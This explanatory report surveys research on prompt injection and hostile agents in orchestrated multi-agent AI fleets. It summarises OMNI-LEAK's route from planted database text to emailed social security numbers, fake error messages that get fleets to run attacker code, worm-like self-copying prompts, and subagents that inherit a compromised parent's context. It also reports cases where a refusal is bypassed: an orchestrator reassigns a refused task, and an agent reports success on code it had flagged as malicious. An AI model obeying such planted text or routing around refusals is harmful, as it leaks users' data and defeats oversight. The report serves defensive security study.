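# Attacks on lightly supervised subagents in human-led fleets of AI agents

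## What does the human in charge of a fleet of AI agents see?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through other software and reading the result. Its tools are the software it can act through, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. Many products now use several agents for one job. The orchestrator is the agent that receives a person's request, divides it into parts, assigns them and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that carries out one of those parts. A fleet is an orchestrator and its subagents, working for one person or organisation.

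The person in charge of a fleet normally talks to the orchestrator and reads its report. Much of the contact with web pages, files and outside services happens further down, in exchanges between programs that the person seldom opens. This worries security researchers because an attacker who reaches a subagent may be working in the part of the system that people check least. Separate evidence is needed to show whether attackers actually target subagents, and whether thin oversight is the reason.

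### One request, three agents

Suppose an office manager wants a restaurant for a staff dinner. The manager's fleet has an orchestrator and two subagents: a web reader with a browser but no mailbox, and an email sender with the mailbox and address book but no browser. An agent's privilege is what it is technically able to do, given its tools, data and accounts. In this fleet, an outsider would most like to use the email sender's privilege.

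Each agent works in its own context, the running text that its model reads: instructions, messages and the results of its own actions. Vendors deliberately keep these contexts separate. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends using a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results and logs. Elsewhere in the manual, Anthropic says that intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent and only the final message goes back to the parent. OpenAI's *Subagents*, which covers the rival agent Codex, similarly warns that a main conversation full of noisy intermediate output can become less reliable over time.

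The separation that keeps the orchestrator's context tidy also keeps the details away from the person. Here is the dinner request, step by step.

| What happens | What the office manager sees by default |
|---|---|
| The manager types the request | The request |
| The orchestrator splits the job and writes an instruction for the web reader | Perhaps a plan to approve, seldom the instruction |
| The web reader opens a dozen pages | Little or nothing |
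| The web reader returns a short summary to the orchestrator | Little or nothing |
| The orchestrator picks a restaurant and instructs the email sender | Little or nothing |
| The email sender drafts a message and requests permission to send it | An approval prompt, if the product still shows them |
| The orchestrator reports back | The final report |

Only the web reader sees the restaurant's own web page. When the manager looks at the draft email, the choice behind it has already been made, based on a summary that one agent wrote and another acted on.

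Subagent activity that is hidden by default may still be open to inspection. According to OpenAI, Codex users can switch to a subagent's thread and inspect it, and a subagent's approval request can appear while the user is looking at the main thread. But the user has to decide to look at the subagent's thread and then make sense of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said of subagents' activity and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". A builder of multi-agent systems in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) wanted the interface to be a group chat, so that people could scroll through every message.

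The human can lose track of what the agents are doing even without an attack. In an example from *Designing The Internet of Agents* (2025), a booking agent reserves a hotel, a budget agent cancels it for somewhere cheaper, and a calendar agent fills the diary around the cancelled booking, with no explanation that the traveller can see. Even full logs would be of limited help. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that planning and deliberation are spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning.

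### Who the attacker is

A language model receives both instructions and information as text and does not reliably distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker can type a hostile instruction to the agent (direct prompt injection) or hide one in content that the agent will read while working for someone else (indirect prompt injection). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists files, web pages and tool outputs as places where such instructions can appear. The office manager is not an attacker, so the concern here is indirect injection. A restaurant's page, or a customer review on it, could contain instructions meant for any agent that loads it.

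The distinction weakens inside a fleet. Anthropic's engineers explain that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message within a subagent, so any task that arrives looks fully authorised. If a planted instruction gets into the web reader's summary and the orchestrator repeats it to the email sender, the email sender receives it as an ordinary assignment.

Other attackers supply one of the agents. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) describes a market increasingly exposed to this, in which assistants such as Gemini on Android, Xiaomi's XiaoAi and ByteDance's Doubao increasingly connect to external agents and services, and companies including Alipay and Shopify offer services for agents to use. The orchestrator decides which agents take part in a task and what information each gets. An attacker who gets a hostile agent picked does not need to hide text on a web page, because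 the orchestrator gives that agent the task and its data.

An attacker who poisons a page usually cannot tell which agent will load it or whether anyone is monitoring that agent. One who supplies an agent sees at least the instructions that agent receives, and over many tasks could learn which oddities nobody questions.

### Why oversight gathers at the top

People supervise agents at the points where they can follow the work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and then analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In those discussions, developers put their effort into the plan, partly to have less to supervise later. While the agent ran, some of the 19 watched it and some left it alone; one said of these stretches, "I just watch YouTube". In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about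 supervision, of which 366 concerned reviewing finished work, 204 planning, and only 73 monitoring an agent as it ran. These counts show what people post about, which might differ from how they spend their time. Some developers also passed supervision to other agents, for instance by having one model criticise another's plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin oversight as early as configuration and planning.

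Approval prompts are the only device that regularly shows the person a job in progress, and the figures on them are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; Anthropic had reported 93% earlier that year. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but a rejection suggests that somebody read it.

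Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

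These results should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic published them to justify making its automated check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where no project of their own was at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% might also partly reflect who reached fifty prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. Even so, the true detection rate could be well above the measured 13.6% and human approvers would still not be a dependable barrier. The measured rate is also lower than people's descriptions of their own habits would suggest. Among the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

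None of these figures is specific to prompts from subagents. Applying them to fleets is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because more agents working at once produce more requests, and people become less attentive as requests pile up. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation and warn that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to get something done while also judging whether each step is safe, and every approval interrupts the work. The information needed to judge safety (reasoning traces, choices of tool, exchanges between components) arrives faster than anyone can read it. Meanwhile, long reliance on the system dulls the skills needed to spot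 a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less ready to step in as the machine improves. When an orchestrator manages several agents, the user also has to notice when one agent has not passed on information that it should have given another.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better logs and explanations would help, but argue that they won't fix the problem, because reading explanations uses attention the overseer is already running out of, and explanations can make people trust a wrong result more. They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Its claims about approval fatigue have the strongest direct support. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether the overseer notices, which is close to what Anthropic did with its swapped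 prompts.

Vendors have begun to replace approval prompts with automated checks. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have sent actions through the automated check by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. According to OpenAI, its Auto-review feature has a separate Codex agent assess requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally runs. Going by Anthropic's numbers, this is probably safer than relying on a tired human. It also means that the office manager may see only the plan and the final report, and never the draft email.

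Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. This includes being able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and override it. Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the legislators had in mind a fairly bounded system that presents a result to a reviewer. In a fleet, they write, agents pass work from one to the next, and each agent's intermediate output is "never individually presented to a human". "Never" is too strong for coding tools, since a Codex user can open a subagent's thread, but it fairly describes what happens by default.

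As a result, they argue, nobody has a validated method for telling whether oversight keeps pace with risk along such a chain, so nobody will be able to check compliance with any standard that sets requirements for it. They leave open whether Article 14 already permits supervision by later audit or whether the EU would have to amend it. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could have prevented. Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so it would apply to a recruitment fleet but not to a fleet built the same way to book dinners.

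### Three claims that people run together

Talk of attacks on subagents tends to slide between three statements:

1. Attacks enter fleets through subagents.
2. Subagents are easier to subvert than orchestrators.
3. Attackers choose subagents because people watch them less.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In the dinner fleet, hostile text will usually arrive through the web reader, because it is the agent that reads the web. This would be true even if the web reader were the hardest agent in the fleet to fool and a monitor checked everything it did. A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects agents' messages or actions and can raise an alarm or block them.

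To show that attacks enter through subagents, an investigator has to trace each attack back to the agent that first took in the hostile content. A raw count of these entry points can make subagents look more vulnerable than they are. If subagents load 95 of every 100 outside documents, and hostile documents are equally common in what subagents and other agents load, subagents will be the entry point about 95 times in 100 even if they are no more vulnerable than other agents.

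A controlled experiment could test whether subagents are easier to subvert than orchestrators. Researchers would deliver the same attack to an orchestrator and to a subagent and compare the attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Both agents need the same model and privileges; otherwise the experiment may only be comparing a weak model with a strong one. The choice of goal also matters, because getting a web-reading agent to repeat a falsehood about a menu is a much smaller success than getting an email-sending agent to forward the address book.

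The claim about attackers' choices needs the most evidence because it concerns motive. Researchers would need to vary coverage, the probability that a given agent's activity is inspected, while leaving the rest of the fleet unchanged, and then see whether attackers switch targets. Moving from a watched target to a less watched one because of the watching is called displacement. Outside the laboratory, researchers would want records of attempted attacks, including failed ones, and some sign that the attacker could tell where the monitors were.

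Real-world data on agent failures remain scarce, according to Reid and colleagues. They note that public incident databases include harms only after they become public, and that companies have a reputational reason not to disclose them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) explicitly sets out to describe threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that are "not yet widely observed in practice". Agents that nobody inspects also generate the fewest reports, so a short list of known attacks on subagents could mean either that attacks are rare or that few are noticed.

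## How does an attack on one subagent reach the rest of the fleet?

An attacker who hijacks the web reader in the dinner fleet still needs the email sender to act in order to steal the address book. The attacker reaches the email sender through the orchestrator.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a fleet with much the same layout and tested whether a single piece of planted text could travel that route.

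### From a database entry to an outgoing email

Their fleet answers questions about a company's staff. A database agent looks things up, a notification agent sends emails, and an orchestrator directs both. The database has a public table and a private table of employees' social security numbers. The database agent has the same access rights as the user. If the user has no right to the private table, the agent can't read it or even find out that it exists.

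This defeats an attacker who simply logs in and asks. However cleverly she words the request, the agent working for her has no route to the data. So she lets somebody else do the asking:

1. The attacker gets some text into a field of the public table.
2. A user with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
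3. The database agent follows the text and fetches the social security numbers.
4. Its report to the orchestrator contains the numbers, along with a direction to send them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator gives the notification agent the job of sending them, and the email goes out.

Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets into the table. They suggest that a junior employee with permission to add records could enter it, or that it could be in a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically.

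A hijacked subagent in this fleet can still cause harm through the others, even though the subagents have no information about one another, because the orchestrator passes work between them. The database agent only has to return a report that mentions sending something, and the orchestrator can give that task to the notification agent.

Access control fails here even though every check gives the correct result. The user may read the private table, so the database agent may read it for her. The notification agent may send email, and the orchestrator may tell it to. No check covers where the request to send the numbers originated. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Reid and colleagues describe a version between agents, in which an agent without permission passes a request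 to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as properly authorised.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack through an inbox. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices, and one of the messages requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without telling it that the user only gave permission to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify which program is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

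### How often the theft succeeded

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions: one for an attacker who knows how the private table is laid out and one for an attacker who doesn't. They tried each version on three databases, with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table, and paired it with each of five harmless questions. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

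The table gives the average number of questions that users had to ask for each successful theft. The ranges cover the three databases.

| Model used for all the agents | Attacker knows the table layout | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no thefts on the others | No thefts |
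| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

A few entries differ in the paper's appendix. For example, the appendix lists 13 rather than 9 for GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

At least one attack worked on every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but success rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every six questions, while o4-mini did so once in 3,000 runs. The size of the database made no consistent difference. Naik and colleagues play down the advantage of knowing the table layout, but for GPT-4.1 that knowledge cut the number of questions roughly in half, and by two-thirds on the largest database.

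The averages also hide large differences between the attack texts. Against GPT-4.1, the three texts that demanded a fixed output format succeeded once in 900 runs in total, while a text that combined several kinds of pressure worked about once in every 9 to 25 questions. An attacker who could first test attack texts on the same model would therefore do better than the table suggests. But the planted text often spoiled the answer to the user's question. With GPT-4.1, the share of correct answers fell from at least 92% to between 62% and 78%, so an attentive user might notice a problem with the database well before a theft succeeded.

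Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at theft by email, but it sometimes failed when Naik and colleagues tested fleets with no notification agent. In those fleets, the planted text called for copying the private numbers into the public table, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so about once in every 9 to 15 questions when the attacker knew the table layout. In the email fleet, it had often flagged the planted text as suspicious. Naik and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that Anthropic had trained it to recognise phishing attempts that involve strange email addresses.

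Adding agents to the email fleet had no consistent effect on theft. With a report writer and a scheduler added, GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to steal from as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash became at least twice as hard to steal from when the attacker did not know the table layout, and GPT-4.1 became easier in some tests and harder in others. The two new agents played no part in the theft, so this comparison tests a larger team but not a longer chain of steps.

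The paper also compares a database agent working alone with the same agent behind an orchestrator. In both cases, the attacker's goal was to get data copied to the public table. With GPT-4.1 and an attacker who did not know the layout, adding the orchestrator raised the rate of thefts from one in every 167 to 250 questions to one in every 42 to 63. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attacks when working alone, but they occasionally succeeded when it worked behind an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to steal from. The paper does not explain the pattern. One possibility is that the orchestrator's standing instructions tell it to follow up when a reply is unclear, which would give the planted text a second chance to work.

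### What a rate of 1 in 500 means

Naik and colleagues warn that attacks with low success rates are still dangerous. They write that in a company of 100 people, a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak the data within five days. This is consistent with each employee asking one question a day, which makes 500 questions in five days. Five days is then the average wait for a leak. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%, and it reaches 95% after about 15 days.

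The example also assumes that all 100 people may read the private table, that every question brings up the planted text, and that nobody removes the text. In the experiment, the researchers made an encounter likely by putting the text in the department field and asking only about departments. If instead five of the 100 employees may see social security numbers, and one in ten of their questions brings up the planted text, the fleet handles one dangerous question every two days. The average wait for a theft then grows from five days to 1,000. With GPT-4.1 mini, at one theft in every six dangerous questions, the average wait would be 12 days.

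The rate of 1 in 500 is uncertain. It matches the result for o4-mini on the smallest database, which was a single success in 500 runs. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

### When a subagent refuses

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, eleven months before OMNI-LEAK, that a subagent's report could redirect a whole fleet. They planted a fake error message in a file or web page, with instructions to fix the error by running a program. The subagent that opened the file or page reported the error, as it should with a real one. The orchestrator was trying to finish the user's task, so it told the code-running agent to run the program, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

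Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building fleets, with two models from OpenAI and two from Google. For attacks that began on a web page, they report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Averaging their figures for individual models gives somewhat higher rates, 49% to 77%, apparently because the paper swapped some of AutoGen's averages with those for attacks through local files. AutoGen agents using GPT-4o mini ran the attacker's code every time when they took turns in a fixed order, so the attack can work without an orchestrator that chooses the next agent.

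At least for GPT-4o, how the request arrived mattered more than the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it outright, but it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web attacks when the request arrived as an error report inside a fleet. Standard prompt injections, which openly give the agent a new order, almost never worked. The Google models are weaker evidence that the route matters more, because they ran the code in about four of every ten direct requests.

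The attacks stole data less often than they took over the computer. On CrewAI with GPT-4o throughout, web attacks took control in 62% of attempts and stole data in 27%. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to data theft requiring more steps, each of which can fail.

In some runs a refusal did not stop the attack. In one AutoGen test, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI tests, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run it. Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and do not say how often they happened. Such cases are unsurprising, because a useful orchestrator tries another way when an agent fails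 at a step, and nothing in these frameworks made it treat a safety refusal differently from a missing file.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing in another framework, LangGraph. A subagent refused a harmful task and returned control to the orchestrator, which gave the task to a second subagent that completed it. In a fleet built with Microsoft's Magentic-One, the orchestrator noticed the harmful aim but still passed on a narrow instruction, and the subagent did not recognize the harm. The user was the attacker in these tests, so they show how a warning gets lost inside a fleet, but not how an outsider gets in.

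Other experiments found that agents trust one another too readily. Every model tested in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) ran malicious code when another agent requested it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system had a success rate of 31.2% before the researchers added defences.

### What a report leaves out

Newer products resist the cruder attacks. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among files that Claude Code and Codex had to search. Text that openly gave instructions to AI readers failed everywhere they tried it. Forgeries that just looked like records did better when the orchestrator had to rely on a report from a cheaper subagent. One kind of forgery led Claude Code to a wrong answer on 20 of 180 questions, and another did so on 75. One of the two also misled Codex on 44 of 180. A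 wrong answer is less serious than a stolen database, but a fleet that acts on it could still do damage.

Each forgery contained signs that a careful reader could spot, such as a missing reference line. When Claude Code's orchestrator opened the files itself, it mentioned the missing line in all 180 runs of the more successful attack and accepted the forgery once. When the cheaper subagent read the files, it mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 runs. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the subagent did not mention it (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where it did (22%).

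The missing warning therefore seems to explain much but not all of the harm, since the orchestrator sometimes accepted a record that the report had flagged. The evidence is correlational, because Wang and Mannby did not control what the subagent included. With the other forgery they tried on Claude Code, reports that left out the warning did not lead to significantly more wrong answers. The orchestrator also did about half as much checking when it delegated. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking the original took one quick search.

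OMNI-LEAK, by Naik and colleagues, describes a similar case in which the database agent ran on a weaker model and the orchestrator ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, so the text that reached the orchestrator no longer looked suspicious.

A second opinion from another subagent does not reliably protect the orchestrator from a harmful one. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems in which one subagent had a harmful goal and three worked faithfully for the user. Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator acted on the harmful response in 72.0% of cases on average. This figure does not measure actual damage. Kimi K3 acted on the harmful response in 92% of such cases but had the lowest harm score of the 16 systems.

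### What new subagents inherit

An attack can also spread when a compromised agent creates a subagent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what the new subagent receives from its compromised parent, mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

OpenClaw can create subagents that hold a continuing conversation and subagents that do one job and report back. According to Cai and colleagues, a conversational subagent starts with a full copy of its parent's context, including the chat history and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's login credentials. In their formal model, the subagent's memory is identical to its parent's at the moment of creation, so any hostile text in the parent's memory at that moment is also in the subagent's, and in that of every further subagent created the same way. Single-job subagents receive the text only if it is in the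 instructions written for them.

In one demonstration, researchers told the main agent to read out a particular file whenever a certain everyday word came up. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the subagent, it read out the file, although nobody had told it about either.

If someone removes hostile text from the parent, subagents created earlier still have their copies. Cai and colleagues derive this from their model and demonstrate a related failure. Their main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, but the record stayed the same after a subagent changed the file.

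OpenClaw gave subagents nearly all the available tools, whatever their job. In one test, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose set up a disguised program to start whenever the user logged in. The researchers had switched on command-line access for their tests, so the setup was not quite the default one. In another test, a subagent shut down a sibling subagent when told to, which could matter a great deal if the sibling's job were to check the others' work.

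All these failures also occurred with models from five other companies, which supports the researchers' view that the fault lies in the framework. But they don't report success rates for their demonstrations, so it is unclear how reliably the attacks work. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, create only single-job subagents and pass less on to them. Cai and colleagues regard this as a side effect of having fewer features, since neither framework enforces a limit on what the parent may pass on.

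Leaving the choice to the parent is risky even without an attacker. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 33 commercial models on writing instructions for subagents and found that they struggled to give each subagent only the information its role required. Some included irrelevant material or details meant for another role. A parent with hostile text in its context could pass that text to its subagents in the same way.

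Cai and colleagues assume that the parent agent is already compromised. OMNI-LEAK suggests how an attacker could compromise it through a subagent, because the subagent's report becomes part of the orchestrator's context. Neither study tested the whole route, from one hijacked subagent up to the orchestrator and down into new subagents.

### Prompts that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea of a prompt that spreads through a team of agents, though an earlier "AI worm" had spread between different users' email assistants. Lee and Tiwari planted text that made an agent drop its own task, carry out the attacker's, and copy the text into its output for the next agent to read. They tested it on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

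Self-copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that setup, an instruction that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. A self-copying instruction went further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history, because one agent that ignored it stopped the spread. In a simulated town of 50 agents talking in pairs, the self-copying instruction reached everyone in about 11 turns, but only when it also made agents rate it as an important memory. Otherwise, it soon stopped spreading.

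*AgentWorm* (2026) later showed an attack spreading from one OpenClaw agent to another on a test network, using the unmodified OpenClaw software. The attacker does not need to break into the channels between agents, because a compromised agent passes the attacker's text along in its normal messages (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

An attack on a fleet with an orchestrator can be simpler. In OMNI-LEAK, the notification agent needs only an address and some information to send, so it never has to read the planted text. Training that agent to recognise hostile text would do little good, since the orchestrator's instruction may not contain any.

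### Which links carry the attack

These attacks spread mainly through the subagent's report. The report turns an outsider's text into a message from inside the fleet, and GPT-4o's results show how much difference that can make. The report may also omit details that would have revealed the attack, and a better model in the orchestrator helps only if it receives that evidence.

Inherited context does more to prolong an attack than to start one. It can carry hostile text to agents created after the attack began, and preserve that text after someone has removed it from the parent. The size of this effect depends heavily on the framework, and it may be very small in a fleet where every subagent starts from a short, well-chosen brief.

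The fleet's combined privileges determine what an attacker can take. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent had no email access and the notification agent could not access the database, but the orchestrator combined their work, so the fleet as a whole could read a stranger's text, open private records and send messages out. Dividing tools among subagents therefore protects the data only if something also limits what the orchestrator can pass between them. Even removing the notification agent did not make the data safe, because the database agent could still copy private numbers into a table that other people could read.

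## Are subagents easier to attack than the orchestrator?

In one detailed comparison, attacks on subagents succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on the orchestrator. But the subagents in that test were reading outside material, while the orchestrator mostly faced hostile user input and messages from within the fleet. Other experiments suggest that what an agent reads, and which model it runs on, explain more of the gap than its role as subagent or orchestrator does.

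### Fourteen kinds of attack

For *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent fleet that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among a retrieval agent that reads company filings, a code agent that runs calculations, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that checks results against regulations, and an output agent. The attacker can supply text that at least one agent reads, but controls none of the agents. An attack succeeds if the targeted agent does something outside its permitted role.

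Paul and Nandy wrote 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of attack and reworked the ones that failed in early rounds. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers ran every attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and published the highest of the three success rates.

| How the attack arrives | Kinds of attack | Target | Success rate |
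|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | Orchestrator | 16% to 22% |
| Tool outputs, such as documents and replies from outside services | 3 | One named subagent | 38% to 48% |
| Descriptions of the available tools | 1 | Orchestrator and code agent | 42% |
| Messages between agents | 2 | Orchestrator | 26% to 28% |
| Messages between agents | 2 | Any agent | 34% to 36% |
| Manipulation of how the orchestrator assigns, combines or ends work | 3 | Orchestrator | 24% to 32% |

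The three kinds of attack aimed only at a named subagent succeeded in 43% of attempts on average, compared with 24% for the eight kinds aimed only at the orchestrator.

Paul and Nandy nevertheless call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent, because it is the target of the most kinds of attack. They count eight, though their table lists nine including one shared with the code agent. Either count reflects the researchers' choice of targets, not how well the orchestrator resists attack. Their finding that 67% of the agents (four of six) are vulnerable has a similar weakness, because only four agents are the named target of any attack.

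The gap between user input (28 successes in 150 attempts) and tool outputs (65 in 150) is too large to be chance. It is still hard to interpret, because the paper reports only the highest rate for each attack, so one figure may come from GPT-4o and the next from Llama. The paper doesn't give results for a single model across all the attacks.

### Rank or reading matter?

Paul and Nandy gave the poisoned documents to subagents and the hostile user input to the orchestrator, so rank and channel changed together:

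| | Hostile user input | Hostile tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 16% to 22% | Not tested |
| Subagent | Not tested | 38% to 48% |

The attack through tool descriptions comes closest to filling the gap. It targeted both the orchestrator and the code agent, and its 42% success rate is within the range for subagents. The paper doesn't report separate figures for the two agents, so this is only a hint. The orchestrator's results also vary by route. Attacks on it succeeded about 19% of the time through user input, and about 28% of the time when they came through messages or interfered with its coordination.

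Tests of single models outside a fleet show similar differences. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a low failure rate for direct injection and higher rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied even more between settings. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated software through a graphical interface with no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%.

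User input is also an odd way to test an orchestrator in a human-led fleet, because the orchestrator is supposed to do what the office manager types. An attacker who can type in the manager's place already has a good deal of control. An orchestrator that resists four out of five hostile instructions in its user's messages might do much better or much worse when the instructions are on a restaurant's web page.

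### What the defences reveal

Paul and Nandy's tests of four defences give some further evidence. They added the defences to the fleet one at a time, then all together, and measured the average success rate for each group of attacks. The tool-output column includes the attack through tool descriptions.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
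|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning content at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detecting unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing attaches to each message a cryptographic proof of its sender and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Signing did nothing against hostile tool outputs, which come from outside the fleet and reach the subagent without passing through another agent. Cleaning checks that content has the expected structure and length, and uses a small classifier to look for instructions hidden in data. It cut the success rate of tool-output attacks from 43% to 9.5%.

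With cleaning in place, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 9.5% of the time and attacks through user input 8.4%. Before cleaning, the gap was 24 percentage points. This fits the view that the danger comes from the content, since more of the gap might have remained if subagents were inherently easier to fool. But the cleaner may have caught most attacks of any kind, which would also bring the two rates together.

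Some of these figures are hard to square with one another:

- Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four kinds of message attack. The fourth floods an agent with long replies until its instructions drop out of its context, and it worked 28% of the time. If signing left that attack alone, the average for the group could not fall below 7%, yet the paper reports 2.8%.
- A hijacked agent can presumably still sign its own messages, so a valid signature would not make them safe.
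- The cleaner has a length limit meant to prevent flooding, but the average for message attacks stayed at 31%.
- The paper gives 4.2% as the overall success rate with all four defences. Weighting each group by its number of attacks, which reproduces the paper's starting figure of about 31%, gives 3.2%.

None of this overturns the large differences, but the figures are unlikely to be accurate to the decimal place. The researchers also warn that they used a fixed set of attack texts, and they cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. Signing and cleaning together added only 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job, but the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

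### When the attacker already controls an agent

In two 2025 benchmarks, by contrast, attacks through the user's request worked better than attacks through tools. The benchmarks also tested fleets in which one agent was hostile from the start.

For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (2025), Nöther, Singla and Radanovic built five teams of agents, including a travel planner, a personal assistant and a small software company. They devised 238 harmful actions for the teams to resist, such as sending a phishing message or deleting a file. In the main test, a hostile agent kept up its normal role while trying to persuade another agent to take the harmful action. They left out cases where the hostile agent could have taken the action itself. In other tests, they added a blunt override instruction to the user's request or to a tool's output.

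*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in four-agent teams working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with 50 attacks of each type. The *TAMAS* figures in the table are averages for Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator. The figures from Nöther and colleagues are averages over six models and the four teams that used tools.

| Route | Nöther and colleagues | Kavathekar and colleagues |
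|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 52% | 82% |
| Tool output | 35% | 27% |
| One hostile agent | 30% from an average position, 64% if any position works | 44% |

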